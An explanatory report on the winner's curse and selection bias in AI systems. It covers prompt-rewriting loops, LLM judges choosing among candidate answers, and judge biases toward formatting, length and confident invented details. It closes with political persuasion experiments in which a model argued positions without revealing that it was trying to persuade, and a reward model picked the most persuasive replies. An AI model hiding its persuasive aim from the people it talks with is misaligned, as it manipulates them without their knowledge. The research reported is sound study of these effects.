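Selection can also happen once, before a system goes into use. A developer, or the system itself, writes several versions of an instruction, tests each on questions with known answers, and keeps the most accurate one. Every user then gets outputs produced with that instruction. The test score can measure exactly what the developer wants, so it can avoid the blind spots of a reward model. But the test is usually short, so a version can do well by luck.

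### From oil leases to decision analysis

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the winner's curse in a 1971 article, to which AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* traces the term. According to Kagel and Levin's *Winner's Curse*, the engineers claimed that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns "year after year" on drilling rights won at early offshore auctions. The oil under a tract is worth roughly the same to any company, but nobody knows how much there is, so each company bids on its own estimate. Companies therefore tend to win the tracts they have overestimated. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later paper, supported this claim with a formal model and extended it well beyond oil.

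This can happen even when bidders aren't optimists. Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class of students. The average bid will very probably be below the coins' value, because people are cautious, but the winning bid will still be above it.

The effect also occurs without rivals. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

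The expected disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper, when the true values are one standard deviation apart. The best option is then chosen 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the best option is chosen 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

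### How much the winning score overstates

Suppose the true quality of the candidates follows a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s. Each score is the true quality plus an independent, bell-shaped error with standard deviation e. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), and among candidates with score x the average true quality is

expected quality = m + h(x − m), where h = s²/(s² + e²).

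The fraction h is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If h is one half, a candidate that scores 10 points above average is really about 5 points above average, and its score on a second test would on average drop to that level. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The highest of K scores lies, on average, κ standard deviations above m. The value of κ depends only on K, and is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The winning score therefore averages m + κ√(s² + e²). Applying the formula for expected quality, the winner's true quality averages m + hκ√(s² + e²), and the difference between the two is

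overstatement = (1 − h) κ √(s² + e²).

With ten candidates, m = 0 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the top score averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Since h is one half, the winner's true quality averages about 1.09. The score is twice the true quality on average, but a quality of 1.09 is still higher than that of 86% of candidates. The table shows the results for more and less accurate tests.

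| Standard deviation of the error | Average winning score | Average true quality of the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |

As the test gets less accurate, the winner's measured score rises and its true quality falls. Its true quality is still above average in every row, so an inflated score doesn't show that selection has raised the error rate.

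### Systems that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that improve their own instructions. In each round, a model reads its current instruction and four mistakes it made while using that instruction, then writes four new versions. The loop scores the new versions on a small set of selection questions and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction on the same questions, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. Like most such loops, theirs used the same selection questions in every round. To learn the true effects of the changes, they also tested instructions on 600 held-out questions that the loop never used for selection.

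The formula above also gives the overstatement here, but with a different definition of e. All four rewrites are compared with the same current instruction. If that instruction happened to do badly on the selection questions, all four look better by the same amount, so the winner doesn't change. We therefore define e to include only the errors that differ between rewrites. The shared error averages zero when the questions are new, but may not when the loop reuses them.

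The formula describes the best-scoring rewrite whether or not the loop adopts it. If most rewrites are harmful, the overstatement is larger among the adopted ones. For example, if a single rewrite lowers true accuracy by 5 points and the test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the loop adopts the rewrite only when luck adds more than 5 points, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases luck adds 7.6 points on average, so the loop records an average gain of 2.6 points even though accuracy has fallen by 5.

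The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving arithmetic problems (GSM8K). Most rewrites were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the model and task, improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. When 16 questions were used to pick the winner, its real lead over the average rewrite in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

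Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with its hypotheses fixed in advance, using two small Qwen models. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction's accuracy on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than on the held-out ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. If a loop's measured error rate was 20% after selecting on 16 questions, its real error rate would typically be 33% to 40%.

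The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but there was no clear improvement on GSM8K. On Banking77, loops with 16 questions raised scores on those questions by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. That drop is within the noise, so the selection was mostly wasted effort but did little damage.

For changes adopted in the first round with 16 questions, the formula, adjusted for acceptance, predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. However, predictions for individual combinations of model and task were off by up to 6 points in either direction. For changes adopted against an already selected instruction, the overstatement was only 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7. This is probably because the current instruction had won partly by luck on those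 same questions, so a new one had to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It makes the loop less likely to adopt changes and may also keep out real improvements, but they did not isolate its effect.

The problem persists with a newer model and with a more elaborate optimizer. Hu and Tang had Qwen3.5-4B refine already competent instructions, using 16 selection questions. In the runs planned at the outset, the loops' apparent gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. They also tested GEPA, a prompt optimizer, starting it from its own best program. With 16 validation questions, its scores implied gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. This does not undermine GEPA's published results, because its developers reported accuracy on separate test sets.

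### Stricter rules for accepting a change

One response is to require a larger measured gain before adopting the winner. If the test errors are independent, the best rule for a single decision is to adopt the winner only when its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite, s is the standard deviation of the true effects, and e is the standard deviation of the test error. For example, if the average rewrite lowers the score by 5 points, s is 5 points, and e is 10 points, the required gain is 20 points. With sixteen times as many questions, e falls to 2.5 points and the required gain falls to 1.25 points.

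Hu and Tang tried a version of this rule calibrated on earlier runs. They also tried choosing a winner on half of the selection questions and adopting it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, these rules ended 2.1 and 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average, though both differences could be due to chance. McNemar's test, a standard significance test, did far worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger. With the smaller model, it adopted two changes in eight runs, compared with 22 under greedy acceptance. Neither of the two was harmful, but the test also blocked most of the real gains. Calibrated thresholds did improve single decisions on fresh questions, so the idea is sound, but 16 questions provide little information for any rule to use.

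### When the candidates hardly differ

If all candidates are equally good, s is zero, and so is h. Selection then doesn't lower quality, and the winner's apparent lead is entirely luck. Marchenko and Somov (2026) found something close to this in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. They scored text-classification prompts by their accuracy on the group of texts the model handled worst. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not and grouped by the identity they mention, the best of 36 prompts beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points.

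To estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce, they resampled the test comments 4,000 times. They subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gains, so that no prompt was really better than the starting one. The largest remaining gain in each resample averaged 2.7 points. The best prompt had therefore gained less than the best of 36 useless prompts would gain on average. The same check supported the result on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, where the best gain was 3.8 points and luck would give 1.4.

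Marchenko and Somov also checked whether the optimizers had discarded better prompts because they selected on noisy validation data. In 12 runs on toxic comments in six languages, the candidate with the best test score in each run beat the prompt the run had returned by 2.1 points on average. But this comparison also suffers from the winner's curse, because it chooses and scores the candidate on the same test data. When they chose the best candidate on one half of the test data and measured it on the other, its advantage was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 1.1. The candidates in each run were practically equivalent, so choosing the wrong one made almost no difference.

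That result comes from one task and one model, and it does not hold in Hu and Tang's TREC runs. In those runs, the true effects of rewrites within a round had a standard deviation of about 7 points or more, and using more questions to choose among them helped. The loss from a noisy choice depends on how much the candidates differ, which an operator can't tell from the winning score.

### Why splitting the data can fail

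Choosing on one half of the data and measuring on the other works for these tasks because every test question has a known answer. In many other problems, nobody has observed the chosen option's outcome, so a model has to predict it. For example, records show how refugees fared in the cities they were sent to, but not how they would have fared elsewhere. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found 55 papers from one leading journal that estimated the benefit of decisions optimized on such data. All but two used a model's predictions to evaluate the new decisions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen them.

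A common safeguard is to split the records in half, fit a model on one half to choose the change, and fit a separate model on the other half to evaluate it. This removes the effect of luck, because the two halves have different random errors. It does not remove errors both models share. These arise when a model is misspecified, meaning its form cannot match the truth however much data it gets.

Bastani and colleagues give an example with one treatment whose dose can range from 0 to 1. The benefit rises steadily from 0 at a dose of 0 to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. A researcher gives people random doses and fits a straight line through the origin. With unlimited data, the line predicts a benefit of 99.5 at the full dose and is typically off by only about 6 across all doses. The optimizer picks the full dose because the line is highest there, but the real benefit at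 that dose is 0. A second sample gives the same line and the same prediction.

More flexible models can fail in a similar way because regularization pulls their predictions towards zero where data are scarce. Models fitted to separate samples share this bias, and an optimizer may favour the options that this bias affects. Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee placement where no assignment could beat a random one. Standard methods still estimated employment gains of about 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% in published work. The simulation doesn't show that the published gains were false. After seeing the criticism, one of the teams developed estimates that don't depend on such a model and used them to establish gains.

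The same problem can affect AI systems graded by a language model. If the LLM judge tends to miss invented details, an instruction that produces more of them may score highest. Testing the winning instruction on new questions with the same judge, or another with the same weakness, corrects for luck but still misses the invented details.

### Correcting the winning score

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction that replaces each score with the expected quality given that score. This is called shrinkage because it pulls scores towards the average. In the example with ten candidates, h is one half, so a top score of 2.18 shrinks to 1.09. Shrinkage leaves the candidates' order unchanged if their tests were equally accurate, but otherwise it can change the winner. Suppose true gains average zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. A measured gain of 8 points on a test with an error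 of 10 shrinks to 0.7, while a gain of 6 points on a test with an error of 2.5 shrinks to 3.5.

Shrinkage needs no further testing, but the operator has to estimate m, s and e. Hu and Tang estimated the shrinkage factor from each loop's records. Across 151 runs with 16 selection questions, this cut the average overstatement of the total gain from 10.8 points to 0.7. Under greedy acceptance, the corrected figures for particular combinations of model and task were still up to 8.5 points too low or 5.8 too high, because shrinkage could not remove the error that all rewrites share. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a more elaborate version at Meta and found it beat existing methods even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

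A fresh test set removes the bias without any assumptions about the candidates. Hu and Tang scored only the starting and current instructions on 64 questions not used in selection. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself, and the reported gain was then right on average. Its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, but the average real gain was only 6.2 points, so a single such test is weak evidence of whether a particular loop has improved. Detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. The set is also no longer fresh once someone uses it to choose between candidates, so testing five finalists on it and publishing the best result brings the winner's curse back.

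An operator who has only the selection data can still calculate a valid margin of error. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, is too narrow for the winning candidate. With ten equally good candidates and independent errors, it contains the winner's true value only 78% of the time, and with a hundred, 8%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% error rate among the candidates. For ten candidates, this widens the interval to 2.8 standard errors either side, even when one candidate is so far ahead that luck is very unlikely to have decided the result.

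The zoom correction from *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) adjusts the winner's interval to how close the candidates are. It considers every possible set of true values for the candidates and keeps a set if every observed score is within a margin of error of its true value. A candidate whose true value is far below the best gets a wide margin, equal to half its distance from the best. The remaining candidates share a narrower margin, chosen so that the chance of any score falling outside its margin is at most 5%. The winner's interval runs from its lowest to its highest true value among the sets kept. When there is a clear winner, the interval approaches the usual 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, because the distant candidates use up little of the permitted 5%.

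Other methods calculate an interval conditional on this candidate having won, but these intervals are often very wide when the top scores are close. The zoom correction avoids this, and it also works when the candidates' errors are related in unknown ways. But it assumes that each score is right on average. If the scores come from a biased judge, the interval is valid only for the judge's average verdict, which may be far from the real error rate.

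### Error rates measured on the data used to choose

Suppose a company tests twenty prompts on 200 outputs each and publishes the lowest error rate. If all twenty really have an error rate of 10% and their test results are independent, the published figure will average about 6%, but users will see errors 10% of the time whichever prompt the company picks. With 2,000 outputs each, the published figure will average about 8.8%. Using the same questions for every prompt usually reduces the gap, because an unusually easy or hard set of questions tends to move all the measured rates in the same direction.

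The bias depends on which measure the company used to choose the prompt. If it picked the prompt with the most clicks and then counted errors in the same outputs, the selection would not by itself make the error count too low. The count would be biased only if luck in clicks was correlated with luck in errors, for instance if the test happened to include easy topics that were also popular.

A reader who knows only the winning figure can't correct it for the winner's curse. Marchenko and Somov recommend publishing the number of candidates and the gain that luck alone would produce, and Hu and Tang recommend a held-out score with its standard error. Even a sound estimate applies only to the model that was tested. Marchenko and Somov took four prompts that had significantly improved results for the worst group on Gemma 3 12B and ran them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains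 held on either model, and two of the prompts made results significantly worse on at least one of them.

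## Letting a language model judge pick the answer

An operator who has no suitable reward model can ask an ordinary language model to choose the answer. An LLM judge needs no training on past preferences. It can follow written criteria and check an answer against a source if the operator supplies one, but its verdict is still only a proxy score.

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer at a time, and the system shows the answer with the highest score. This takes n calls for n answers. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and names the better one, and the system shows the answer with the most wins. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, which is 6 for four answers and 120 for sixteen, and twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

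### Agreement across prompts and within one prompt

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference ratings over a large set of answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested whether a judge that passes this check also picks good answers. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, three from a 70-billion-parameter version and one from a 405-billion-parameter version. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, scored every answer from 0 to 100. The reference ratings were quality labels between 0 and 1 that came with the dataset.

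Over all the answers, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the labels was 0.47, which many teams would accept. To measure how good the choices were, Landesberg used

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best answers − random picks),

where each term is an average quality. Recovery is 100% if the judge always picks the best answer, 0% if it does no better than chance, and negative if it does worse. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, when chance alone would give about 25%.

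Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.743, so a recovery of 21% would raise the average to only 0.776. When answers are either right or wrong, recovery is the share of avoidable errors that selection removes. In the earlier GSM8K experiment, the filter with 30% of its verdicts flipped had a recovery of 14%.

The correlation of 0.47 looks better than the recovery because it mixes agreement about which prompts get good answers with agreement about which answers to the same prompt are better. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from every model. A judge that gives high scores to the first group and low scores to the second will produce scores that correlate with the labels. But a system choosing among four answers to one prompt benefits only if the judge scores the better answers higher than the others.

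Landesberg separated the two by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and labels. The correlation between what remained, the within-prompt correlation, was only 0.27. Differences within prompts also made up a small part of the total variation, 26% for the scores and 19% for the labels. Their contribution to the overall correlation is therefore

√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.06.

The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts have good answers. In the extreme case, a judge could give all four answers to each prompt the same score, the average of their labels. Its overall correlation would be √0.81, or 0.90, but it would choose among the four answers no better than picking at random.

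*LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) points out that a judge whose verdicts correlate with human preferences can be good enough for comparing models, because its errors average out over many cases, but may still be poor at selecting a single response.

The within-prompt correlation is a better guide to recovery, and the bell-curve model from the previous section suggests why. If this correlation is r, an answer that scores one standard deviation above its prompt's average is, on average, r standard deviations above it in true quality. The top score among n answers is κ standard deviations above average, so the judge's pick gains rκ, while a perfect pick would gain κ. Recovery is the ratio of these gains, which is r for any number of candidates.

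Landesberg's results for five other judges, on 500 of the prompts, roughly follow this rule.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The rule is only approximate. Two other datasets had nearly equal within-prompt correlations, 0.63 and 0.62, but recoveries of 86.7% and 49.5%. In the table, GPT-5.2 also recovered more than three times as much as GPT-5 had in the main test, so one judge's result doesn't reliably predict another's, even when both come from the same company.

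The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better than it is. Landesberg's dataset included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Adding it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the four serious answers apart. In practice, the candidates usually come from one model and are fairly similar. Landesberg tested this case with four answers from Llama-3.3-70B, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 for the reference labels. Recovery was only 2.2%, but the test had just 24 prompts.

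Most of these figures concern general quality, but one of Landesberg's tests measured errors on 512 mathematics problems, with answers marked right or wrong. Choosing the best of four answers by the judge's scores gave a recovery of 31.8%. This lowered the error rate users see, but most of the avoidable errors remained.

### What ties do

GPT-5 could have given each answer any whole number from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores. As a result, 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had equal scores, and on 99% of prompts at least two answers tied for the top score. The system then has to break the tie some other way, usually at random.

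With random tie-breaking, the judge helps only by excluding answers rated below the top group. Users see the error rate within that group, which is the pool's error rate if all the answers tie. Ties can keep the judge from removing errors, but they don't add any.

A tie-breaking rule that isn't random can add errors if it favours wrong answers. Always taking the longest of the tied answers, for example, would mean choosing by length on most prompts. Landesberg adjusted the scores of all five judges in the table for answer length, which broke ties. Recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but the judges' agreement with the labels on which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 points.

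Asking the judge for more scores is a safer way to break ties. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge score every answer five times and averaged the results. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, and accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. This took 20 judge calls per prompt instead of four. Rescoring only the top two answers when the lead was small gave 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 calls.

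### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to pick the better one when it sees them side by side. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, with GPT-5 either scoring the two answers separately or comparing them directly. Separate scoring produced ties on 59.8% of pairs, and direct comparison on 3.9%. Direct comparison also raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%.

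The 21.1% is for choosing between two answers, so its closeness to the 21.0% for choosing among four is a coincidence. Both recovery figures are somewhat too high, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. But GPT-5 could clearly tell apart many answers that it had scored equally. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores tied although the labels differed. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it nearly always picked one, and 78.5% of its picks were right.

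The advantage was less consistent with four candidates.

| Landesberg's test | Judge | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of 4, some pairs compared, 3,741 prompts | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of 4, all pairs compared, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |
| Best of 4, all pairs compared, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |

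Pairwise judging did worse than separate scoring with both models when the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt, and it used at least twice as many tokens. The tests are small, and the 79.8% is so far above GPT-5's result on 5,000 prompts that only the comparison within each row means much. The large gain in the second row isn't firm evidence either, because hardly any of those prompts had comparisons for all six pairs. Pairwise judging is well supported for choosing between two answers, but an operator would have to test it on their own system for larger pools.

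In larger pools, a judge's pairwise verdicts can contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no winner. Its verdict may also change when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both problems on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, as they would in best-of-n. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard version, and even the best, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

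People did no better, and on complex tasks their verdicts failed the order test for about a third of pairs. A perfectly consistent judge can also be wrong, for example if it always picks the longer answer.

More votes help only if their errors differ. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of copies of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Stronger judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, but MiniMax-M2.7, one of the better ones, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped.

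### Tests in which a judge made the choice

Results from 2026 range from large gains to a small loss, partly because the judges had different information and different things to look for.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges notice specific errors in the work of research agents, which are AI systems that search for sources and write reports. The researchers took records of agents' work and had a language model insert one flaw into each. Two people checked that the altered version contained the intended flaw and that the original did not. This produced 472 pairs, of which 140 had a flaw in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in the final report. Some flaws were small factual errors, such as changing "selenate" to "selenite", a different selenium compound.

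Fourteen judges scored the original and the flawed version separately, and a judge succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The highest success rates were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. On reports with faithfulness errors, such as invented facts and wrong citations, GPT-5.3-codex succeeded 51.8% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 37.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30.1%.

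A tie counts as a failure, so a success rate below 50% doesn't mean that a judge favoured flawed work. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, almost certainly because it gave both versions the same score. The results mainly show that judges overlook small errors in long documents. With written criteria, scoring a passage at a time raised GPT-5.4's success rate on reports from 38.0% to 55.3%.

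*Time to REFLECT* then simulated best-of-n by putting each original in a pool with four to seven flawed versions. The judge succeeded only if it gave the original the highest score. Success rates were lower than with single pairs, and fell more when the judge read the full record of an agent's work than when it read only the report. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because a judge that scored at random without ties would succeed on half of single pairs but only one in six pools with five flawed versions. This test does measure errors in the selected output, since every alternative to the original has a known flaw. But at least 80% of the candidates in these artificial pools are flawed and nearly identical to the original, so the results can't be read as error rates for real systems.

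*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) found a small loss when a model judge picked the answer. A small model wrote four answers to each of 30 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. DeepSeek-R1-7B, also a small model, then picked one answer per question. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference answer after minor clean-up. The judge's picks were right 10.0% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the first answer and 20.0% for the most common answer.

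These percentages correspond to three, four and six questions out of 30, so the judge got one fewer question right than the first answer did. That difference is far too small to show that judging did harm. In the same paper's larger tests, the judge did slightly better than the alternatives. On 500 GSM8K questions, its picks were right 56.8% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the first answer and 55.8% for the most common one. On 300 HotpotQA questions, its picks were right 15.7% of the time, compared with 15.3% for both alternatives.

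The judge often had no real choice, because all four candidates gave the same answer on 352 of the GSM8K questions and 172 of the HotpotQA questions. On the other 148 GSM8K questions, picking with the judge gave seven more right answers than always taking the first candidate, a gain of about 5 percentage points. Across all three tests, this judge seems to have left the error rate users see nearly unchanged.

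Zhang, Goel and Ahmad got better results by limiting when the same judge could overrule the most common answer. On HotpotQA, the system switched to the judge's choice only if that choice appeared word for word in the retrieved documents and the most common answer was missing from them. If neither appeared, the system could use a separately written answer that did. This gave 26.7% on the 30 questions and 17.3% on the 300. On the 30 questions, the system never replaced a right majority answer with a wrong one.

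Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found much larger gains. Two models wrote answers to 200 medical and 200 science questions, and GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B served as judges. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the selected answers against a rubric of weighted criteria written for each question. The answers picked by each judge scored higher than a single unselected answer in every combination tested. The average gain rose from 7.8 points out of 100 with four candidates to 17.2 points with forty.

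This is close to what the bell-curve model predicts for a judge that is as reliable at the top of the ranking as it is lower down. Since κ is 1.03 for four candidates and 2.16 for forty, the gain should roughly double, from 7.8 to about 16.4. The results showed no sign of overoptimization in this range.

But the judges could read the grader's rubric, an advantage that most deployed systems lack. An operator who already has a list of what a good answer to each question should contain can expect similar help, but nobody has written such a list for a new question from a user. A model also gave the final score, which covered the whole rubric, including omissions as well as errors, so the score doesn't show how the number of false statements changed.

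Even with the rubric, using judges to score unfinished answers could make results worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried a method that repeatedly generates a few continuations of an answer and keeps the ones the judge rates most promising. With four continuations at a time, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the science questions fell from 55.1 without selection to 40.5 with one judge and 45.7 with the other.

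A test with no such advantage found a modest benefit. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) used one small model to write critical-thinking questions about an argument and another to select the best. The selected questions were useful 3.4 percentage points more often than questions picked at random from the same pools, a statistically significant difference. The test compared selected and random outputs directly, but it measured usefulness, not accuracy.

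### Confident, long and well-formatted answers

Style could raise the shown error rate the same way strikingness did in the first worked example, and there is good evidence that judges respond to style. *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Four of the judges strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. This measures only the judges' preferences, because answers with identical content are equally accurate.

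An answer's length and confidence can also affect judges' preferences. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, adding harmless padding to an answer produced a bias score of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, but only about 0.13 for MiniMax. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive shifted the probability of the judges' verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points under ordinary instructions. These results also measure preference rather than the error rate of the answers a judge would select.

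Several studies come closer by making style compete with accuracy.

- *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has judges choose between true and false options, and looks for biases towards length, positive language and expressions of certainty.
- *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) puts seven LLM judges through a catalogue of biases that includes longer but less accurate answers. It also cites a 2024 finding that fake references and rich formatting sway both LLM judges and people.
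- *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses 500 examples of each bias, including assertiveness, citations and specific details, in which the biased choice is the worse answer. For biases other than length, it keeps the two answers similar in length.
- *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measures how often judges choose a factual answer over an invented one, and measures their preference for bullet points separately.

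Tests like these can measure how often a judge picks the false option in a prepared pair. They don't measure the error rate users see in a working system, because that also depends on how often the wrong answers in the pool are more polished than the correct ones.

Suppose a pool has one right and one wrong answer, and one of them is better formatted. The judge picks the right answer 90% of the time when it is better formatted, but only 40% of the time when the wrong answer is. Even with this severe bias, if formatting is unrelated to accuracy, the judge picks the right answer 65% of the time on average, and the error rate falls from 50% to 35%. Selection raises the error rate only if the wrong answer is better formatted in more than 80% of such pools. At 90%, the judge picks the right answer 45% of the time, so the error rate users see is 55%.

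When one model writes several answers to the same prompt, it often formats them alike, in which case a judge's formatting bias has little effect on which answer it picks. A bias toward confidence and specific detail is a greater concern, because an invented figure can make an answer look more certain and more precise. None of these measurements shows how often that happens in real candidate pools.

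The direction of a bias can also vary between models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older trained reward model did better when the correct solution to a GSM8K problem was the long one, while several newer models did better when it was the short one. Simply penalising length could therefore make some filters worse.

Operators can remove markdown before judging, show each pair in both orders, and tell the judge what to ignore. One instruction in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* reads, "A beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong." Removing the markdown is more dependable than telling the judge to ignore it, because the judge never sees the formatting. Operators can't remove confident wording or invented details in the same way without changing what the answer claims.

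## Picking the most persuasive reply in political conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that, unlike the tests of judges' biases, measured both appeal and errors. The experiments used conversations with real people instead of simulated voters, and a reward model chose replies by predicting how much each would change someone's political opinion.

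### How the experiments worked

The project ran three online experiments with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. In total, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, which brings the participant count to 76,977. Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a language model for two to ten turns, and then rated the position again. One position was that the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public spaces. The model had instructions to argue for the position without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The average conversation had seven turns and took nine minutes.

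The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a harmless topic, such as cats or dogs. An effect of 8 points means the conversation moved the average opinion 8 points along the 100-point scale.

The first experiment supplied the reward model's training data, 56,283 conversations in which the participant's change of opinion was known. Hackenburg and colleagues cut off each conversation after successive turns and trained a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to predict the final change from the conversation up to that point. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and ratings of the conversation, to keep it from fitting the training data too closely. The training data contained no information on whether the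 claims were true.

In the second and third experiments, participants were randomly assigned to conversations with or without the reward model. In conversations with it, a language model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. In the others, the participant saw a single unselected reply. This is nearly equivalent to comparing selected replies with random candidates from the same pools. However, the pools are strictly comparable only at the first turn, because each reply shown affects what the participant writes next and therefore what the model drafts. The results describe the effect of selection on whole conversations.

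### How well the automated checker matched professionals

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from 668,823 messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. The ratings measure factual accuracy, not faithfulness to a source, because the models were not reporting on any particular source.

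Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages. Their average accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with the automated ratings, and their average claim counts correlated at 0.87 with GPT-4o's counts. The two professionals' ratings correlated less with each other, at 0.67 for accuracy and 0.78 for the number of claims. The automated checker therefore seems about as good as a single professional at telling more accurate messages from less accurate ones.

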